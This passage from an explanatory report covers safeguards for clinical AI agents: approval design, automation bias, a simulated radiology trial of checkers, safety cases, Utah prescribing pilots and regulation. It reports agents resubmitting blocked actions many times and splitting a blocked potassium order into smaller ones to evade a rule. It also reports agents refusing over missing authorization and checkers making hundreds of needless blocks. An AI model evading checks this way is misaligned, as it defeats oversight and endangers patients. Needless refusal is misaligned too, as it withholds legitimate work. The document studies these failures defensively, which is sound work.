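The doctor also needs more choices than yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an option on Amazon's agent platform that returns control to the person, who can then change the details or add information. In the potassium case, the doctor could request the test, lower the dose, or treat the patient immediately.

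An approval should cover only what the doctor saw. Sankar and colleagues tie each approval to one exact action and to the state of the records at the time, and the agent can use it only once. If the doctor approves 30 mEq and a new result shows a level of 4.5, the approval lapses. Silence should never count as approval, though it did for the early office assistants that Scerri and colleagues described.

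### How approval becomes automatic

People stop reading requests when there are too many, much as they do with alerts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a checker that asks a reviewer about five actions a day with one that asks about five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second checker's reviewer is likely to approve a dangerous one without reading it, even though asking more often looks safer. Some people stop reviewing altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports about files, users had let the agent act without asking.

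People also approve bad actions when they are asked. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that participants approved 40%, 46% or 67% of the overreaching actions they were prompted about, depending on their group. The highest rate came from people who had written their own permission policies beforehand. That group saw only the actions their policies referred back to them, so the higher rate may not mean that writing policies made them less careful.

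Clinicians make similar mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice over one's own judgment. In a 2012 systematic review of the subject, which Chen and colleagues cite, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found that wrong advice from decision-support software made clinicians about 26% more likely to decide wrongly than they were without the software. If clinicians working alone got 10% of such cases wrong, those with bad advice would get about 12.6% wrong.

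Because the agent's proposal influences the doctor, the doctor's approval is not an independent check. For the most dangerous orders, a hospital could have the doctor read the results and enter a dose before seeing the agent's. This takes longer, so it is practical only if the agent rarely asks for approval. The *Singapore Consensus* describes how OpenAI's Operator agent varies human involvement with the task. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines the riskiest tasks.

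### Signs of a badly designed response

An agent may keep resubmitting a blocked action if it isn't told why the action was blocked. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, one small model made 271 blocked attempts at 141 different actions when the checker gave no reasons. Across all five models, giving reasons cut blocked attempts from 983 to 719. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, uses a checker that returns its reason and limits the number of retries.

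When an agent in a hospital reaches the retry limit, the system should switch to the fallback action or refer the decision to a person, and never approve the rejected proposal. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, the system accepted the agent's last proposal after three rejections in a row so that the run could continue. This happened in 28 runs, only one of which succeeded. The checker had given the same reason for all three rejections, so more retries would probably not have helped.

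Resubmission is harder to spot when the agent changes something each time. If the checker blocks an order for 30 mEq and the agent then sends three orders for 10 mEq each, it is trying to get around the rule. The log should group attempts by patient and goal so that the pattern is visible.

Frequent refusals can mean that the agent doesn't know it may ask the user. *DelegationBench* (2026) measures when agents should ask before acting. In 41 of 146 audited refusals, agents cited missing authorization, which they might have obtained by asking the user.

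Managers can find other signs of trouble in the records of what happened after each stop. If doctors approve almost every request within seconds, they are probably not reading the requests, or the agent is asking about orders that don't need a doctor's approval. If the fallback action runs every day, the planner or the checker needs fixing. A stopped order with no later entry is the most serious sign, because the patient may still be waiting for potassium.

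## Testing the check and deciding whether to deploy

Before a hospital lets a checker pass or stop real orders, it has to measure how much harm the checker prevents and how much useful work it blocks. Both also depend on what the agent does after the checker stops an order, so the hospital has to test the checker and agent together, somewhere a mistake can't hurt anyone.

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on paperwork in a simulated radiology department. The agents recorded whether anyone had told the patient's doctor about a finding, prepared notes for a tumour board (the meeting at which specialists decide how to treat a cancer), or updated the status of a recommended follow-up scan. Errors in these records can seriously harm patients. For example, a surgeon may operate on the healthy side of the body if the notes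 give the wrong side.

### The test, step by step

1. Build a simulated workplace. The agent needs records to read, tools that change them, and a clock, because a blood result can only be out of date if the simulation has a date. The radiology team wrote 48 base scenarios about invented patients, 16 for each kind of paperwork. For 43 of them, it made a second version with a misleading statement in one outside document. It had developed its rules and checker on 20 other scenarios, so it could not tune them to the test.
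2. Fix the reference answers. For each version, these list what the agent may write, must write and must not write, and whether it has to ask somebody a question. Three radiologists agreed on the answers and on how serious each scenario's typical error would be. They did so before the main runs, so no agent's performance could influence them. Neither the agents nor the checker could read the answers.
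3. Confirm that the scoring works. The team scripted one correct run and one faulty run for every version, and the scoring program had to tell them apart. Ghafouri's planted errors tested the judges in a similar way. For the potassium agent, the pair might be an order for 30 mEq and one for 300.
4. Run the agent with and without the check, on the same cases and with the same instructions. Six agents worked through all 91 versions at three levels of protection, which makes 1,638 runs.
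5. Count harm, task success and needless blocks together, because a checker that stops everything or nothing would look perfect on one of these counts.

The lowest level of protection included only basic checks, such as whether the agent had permission to write to the record. The next level added 11 rules. For example, a cited document had to exist, be current, and belong to the right patient and examination, and an agent could not claim that a phone call had taken place unless the record showed it. The highest level added a language model, Gemma-4-31B, to judge whether the documents supported each proposed action. An agent could revise each blocked action up to twice.

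The team chose Gemma-4-31B partly because it could run inside the hospital and partly because it did best on 20 correct scripted runs before the main test. It allowed 16 or 17 of them and wrongly stopped the other 3 or 4, while the two other candidates allowed only 12 and 8.

### What the radiology trial found

A high-severity error is one that could immediately affect a patient's care, such as wrongly recording that the patient has no blood clot in the lungs. The table shows averages across the six agents, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

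| Protection | Runs with a high-severity error | Consistent documents | One misleading document | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% (12.7–26.2) | 14.9% | 25.0% | 60.1% |
| With 11 rules | 16.7% (11.0–22.3) | 11.5% | 21.6% | 63.4% |
| With rules and a language model | 13.2% (8.0–18.4) | 8.3% | 17.4% | 64.9% |

Together, the rules and the language model cut high-severity errors by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5), or about a third. The intervals in the table overlap mainly because some scenarios are much harder than others. The team tested every level of protection on the same scenarios, so it could remove much of that variation by comparing the levels within each scenario. The language model accounted for 3.5 points of the drop (0.7 to 6.3). The rules accounted for 2.8, but that could be chance, since the interval runs from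 a drop of 6.1 to a rise of 0.5.

These averages come from an exploratory analysis. The team had planned to analyse each agent separately, and the change in high-severity errors was not clear for any single agent.

The choice of agent affected the rate of high-severity errors more than the safeguards did. With permissions only, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made such errors in 7.3% of runs and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%. With both safeguards, GLM-5.3 made them in 14.6%. Claude may have had a slight advantage because another Claude model helped draft the scenarios.

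Most of the blocks were needless. With both safeguards, 191 of 595 blocks (32%) stopped something wrong, and the other 404 were needless, about three for every four tasks. With the rules alone, 71 of 196 blocks (36%) were justified. Half of the needless ones came from one rule, which rejected any status claim that nobody had written a check for. Designers could prevent many of these by writing the missing checks.

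Needless blocks did little damage to the average here because the agents could revise their work and continue. In one run, though, the safeguards needlessly blocked MiniMax M3's summary four times, and the agent finished without saving it. If every block went to a doctor, doctors would soon start ignoring the warnings, as they do with drug alerts.

Of the 170 runs with at least one justified block, 41 still ended with a high-severity error. Sometimes the agent removed only the claim the checker had flagged and resubmitted the misleading content.

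### Why errors remained when agents obeyed every rule

The rules worked well when the problem was a statement's source. In one scenario, a scan showed an unexpected clot in the lungs, and nobody had recorded telling the patient's doctor. A report on the previous day's chest X-ray mentioned a phone call about a different finding. GLM-5.3 copied that finding into the scan's record as already communicated, which could have led staff to think the doctor knew about the scan. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. The agent removed the entry, asked for someone to contact the doctor urgently, and finished correctly.

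But a document can come from the correct source and still be wrong. In another scenario, a patient's collapsed lung was on the left according to a transfer letter but on the right according to the department's own report. The letter exists and concerns the correct patient, but a rule that checks only those facts can't determine which lung collapsed.

The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the runs that ended in a high-severity error and in 83% of those that didn't. Of the seriously wrong statements they wrote in these runs, 58% cited the document as their source. So the main problem was that the agents believed it, and making them read more would probably not have helped. MiniMax M3 was an exception, because it often made its errors without opening the document.

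The potassium agent could fail in the same way. Suppose a letter from another hospital, dated this morning, describes the patient's kidneys as normal, but the writer copied that sentence from last year's notes. If the rule only requires a recent document about the right patient, the order passes the check.

Eminovic and colleagues also tried a stronger checker, replacing Gemma-4-31B with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents. High-severity errors rose by an estimated 2.1 points, with an interval from a drop of 4.3 to a rise of 8.4. The team suggests that the remaining errors come from false statements that look well supported, which a more capable checker would also accept. That is plausible, but the experiment was too small to settle it, because a further drop of 4 points would still fit the data. The stronger checker did lead to far fewer needless blocks. The safeguards blocked 135 actions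 instead of 240, and a similar share of the blocks were justified.

The agent committed 55% of the high-severity violations when it reported a task as complete, for example when it should first have asked about a contradiction. Eminovic and colleagues recommend flagging any statement that conflicts with another source and having a person confirm before an agent closes a task. An ordinary program can find the conflict when both sources give a number or a side (left or right). If the letter gives a creatinine of 0.9 and the hospital's laboratory reports 2.8, the program can hold the potassium order until somebody explains the difference.

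### What a simulation cannot show

The 13.2% rate does not predict the rate at a real hospital, because it depends on the mix of cases. Nearly half of the 91 versions contained a statement that the team had designed to mislead, and real records probably contain such statements much less often. The scenarios also varied widely in difficulty. With permissions only, no agent made a high-severity error in 21 of the 48 scenarios, while all six agents made one in three others.

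The trial used only invented, text-only documents in German. Real records are longer and contain mistakes that no designer would think of. A program scored the agents' structured entries, and no independent radiologist checked the scoring on those runs. The misleading statements contained no instructions, so the trial provides no evidence about deliberate attacks. Because no real doctor acted on the entries, the trial also couldn't measure injuries or how often somebody would have caught the error in time.

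The size of the test also limits its precision. The team expected a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way for a single agent with 48 scenarios. Halving that margin would take roughly four times as many scenarios, or about 190.

### Making a safety case

Somebody still has to argue from the test results that the agent is safe enough to use, and they do this in a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a British defence standard, which defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence", that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The regulator sets the goals, and the operator has to show how it meets them. This approach suits technology that changes faster than detailed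 regulations can.

A safety case for the potassium agent would start with a narrow claim. For example, on the general wards of one hospital, the agent may order up to 40 mEq of oral potassium for an adult whose level is between 3.1 and 3.5, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its orders will be dangerous. That claim depends on several others:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
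| The team has found the important hazards | A HAZOP or STPA that a pharmacist and a kidney specialist have reviewed, compared with the hospital's past potassium incidents | An incident that matches no hazard on the list |
| The rules mean what the doctors intended | Example plans with known verdicts | A plan that doctors reject and the rules pass |
| No order can bypass the checker | A map of every route to the pharmacy, and deliberate attempts to get around the checker | An order in the pharmacy's log that is missing from the checker's |
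| The checker reads correct, recent values | An audit of the record against the laboratory's own logs | An old result with a new date |
| Few dangerous orders get through | Planted errors, simulated runs with and without the check, and a trial on the hospital's own patients | More dangerous orders than the claim allows |
| Stopped orders reach somebody in time | The time from each stop to treatment, including at night | A patient who waits until morning |
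| The agent stays safe after changes | A repeat of the tests for every new model, rule or record system | An update that nobody announced |

OpenAI offered no fixed version of GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models in the radiology trial, so the company could change the model behind that name at any time without announcing it.

Writing the claims down makes it easier to see when the evidence is too weak. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 orders are dangerous, the hospital needs about 3,000 representative orders, none of them dangerous. A simulation with 48 scenarios can't provide this evidence, even if the team runs it many times.

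Habli and colleagues' version of a safety case has four parts. The table mostly concerns one of them, the whole system in use. Two others cover the AI model, one for models trained for a single purpose and one for general-purpose models. The fourth covers ethics, including trade-offs between safety and other values. For example, an agent that is safe because it refuses every patient whose records are at another hospital may be unfair to those patients.

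Safety cases can also turn into paperwork, as a review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan warned. Critics add, and Habli and colleagues acknowledge, that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. The column listing what would undermine each claim may help a little, because staff can use it to see what to look for once the agent is in use.

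### Releasing the agent in stages

Some of the evidence can only come from real patients. A hospital can collect it gradually, giving the agent more freedom as the results come in.

In silent running, the agent reads real records and proposes orders, but the system sends none of them. Doctors treat their patients as usual without seeing the proposals, so the agent can't influence their decisions. Afterwards, pharmacists compare the proposals with what the doctors ordered. They should review all the disagreements and a sample of the agreements, because a doctor and an agent that both rely on a misdated blood result will agree. Silent running gives a realistic error rate at no risk to patients. It can't show what would have happened if the agent's orders had been carried out, or whether staff would respond to its questions.

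Next, the agent submits its orders and a doctor approves each one. This tests the whole process, including the screens and the waiting times. But people tend to accept what a machine proposes (automation bias), so a high approval rate is weaker evidence than the same rate of agreement in silent running. The hospital can measure how carefully its doctors read the orders by occasionally planting a faulty one, with a later block so that it can never reach a patient.

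The agent can then act alone within limits, perhaps ordering doses of no more than 20 mEq and only for patients whose creatinine was normal that day. People review a sample of its orders afterwards. Before this stage begins, the hospital should write down which results will end it, because stopping becomes harder once staff depend on the agent.

Random audits often miss rare errors. Suppose an agent places 1,000 orders a month and one of them is dangerous. An audit of a random 10% has a 10% chance of including that order, so it would take ten months on average to find the first one. The hospital therefore also needs alarms that cover every patient, such as a daily search for high potassium levels after an order.

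### Staged release in Utah

Utah's pilots begin with human approval, and a company must meet benchmarks before its agent may act alone. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, all the prescribing pilots exclude controlled drugs, and every prescription carries a licensed physician's name. An agent must hand the case to a person if the patient's condition seems to be getting worse, the identity or record doesn't match, or the patient asks. The agreements are supposed to ensure that a company gains nothing by handing over fewer cases. Otherwise, a company that earns money from completed prescriptions would have a reason to weaken its own check.

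The conditions for handing over depend on the medicine. Legion Health's agent renews psychiatric prescriptions and must stop if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

Nolla Health's agent goes further than renewals. It can start adults on acne creams, which makes it the first to issue initial prescriptions, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports. The agent can only choose from treatments approved in advance, and fixed rules exclude people who are pregnant or have severe acne. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the agent prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions each day. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. (The state's own account is stricter in places, and requires two physicians to approve each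 prescription at the start.)

If none of the first 100 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3%. That may be acceptable for a cream that might irritate the skin, but not for potassium. The state seems to agree, since its stated policy is to be less willing to test an agent when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

The state has tightened the conditions under which the renewal service Doctronic can move to the next stage. It originally required 250 supervised renewals across the whole list of medicines, little more than one per medicine, but now requires 250 for each group of medicines. Even after 250 renewals without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be 1.2%. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat but can itself cause dangerous heart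 rhythms.

The results so far come from the phase in which physicians approve every renewal. The first physician agreed with 91% of the renewals that the system recommended, as described earlier, and Fierce Healthcare reports that the figure rises to 97% when it includes those accepted by a second physician. The 97% figure overstates agreement because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, and cleared about two-thirds of them. Second physicians would probably have questioned some of the other 91% if they had reviewed those too. The difference could matter because the state requires at least 95% agreement in pilots like Nolla's, a standard that Doctronic would meet at 97% but not at 91%.

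Physicians considered 31% of the system's clinical referrals overcautious, and one of Doctronic's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Tuning it this way could also increase misses, so the company should repeat the supervised phase after any change.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office judged that its guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely. According to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, physicians agree with the system as often as they agree with one another. This is encouraging for ordinary cases but is weak evidence of how the system handles rare and dangerous ones.

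In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This is a reasonable defence of the supervised phase, but it doesn't support moving beyond it.

A more specific objection, quoted in Drug Topics (2026), is that Doctronic's system can't measure the blood pressure of somebody renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can. Lisinopril can also raise potassium, especially in people with failing kidneys, so a safe renewal may depend on recent blood results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record, and the state's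 slides list better access to records among the planned or completed improvements. Without that access, a checker has to rely on the patient's answers for much of the information it needs.

Doctronic's first term was due to end in October 2026, and any extension needs a new decision from the office. If a severe injury occurs in a pilot like Nolla's, the company must report it within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription.

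### What regulators require

In the United States, the regulation of agents that act without a clinician is unsettled. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device if the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. When an agent orders potassium by itself, no clinician reviews the basis for the order, so the agent probably falls outside this exemption. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could then require evidence of safety and effectiveness before a company sells the agent.

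The FDA has not taken that course in Utah. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot leaves open whether the system is a medical device, whether it needs the FDA's review, and whether anyone but a licensed human may prescribe. Because Utah can suspend only its own rules, a company in the pilot depends partly on the FDA not intervening, and that could change.

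The European Union's AI Act sets more explicit duties for the developer of a high-risk system, who must manage its risks throughout its life, test it against measures and thresholds set in advance, keep technical documentation, and build in automatic logs. People must be able to oversee the system and stop it, and the Act mentions their tendency to rely too much on its output. A safety case covers many of the same things.

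The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first. For AI in products that already need outside safety approval, as many medical devices do, the date is August 2, 2028. A potassium agent would probably fall into the second group. Europe's existing rules for medical devices apply in the meantime, so a hospital still could not install one untested.
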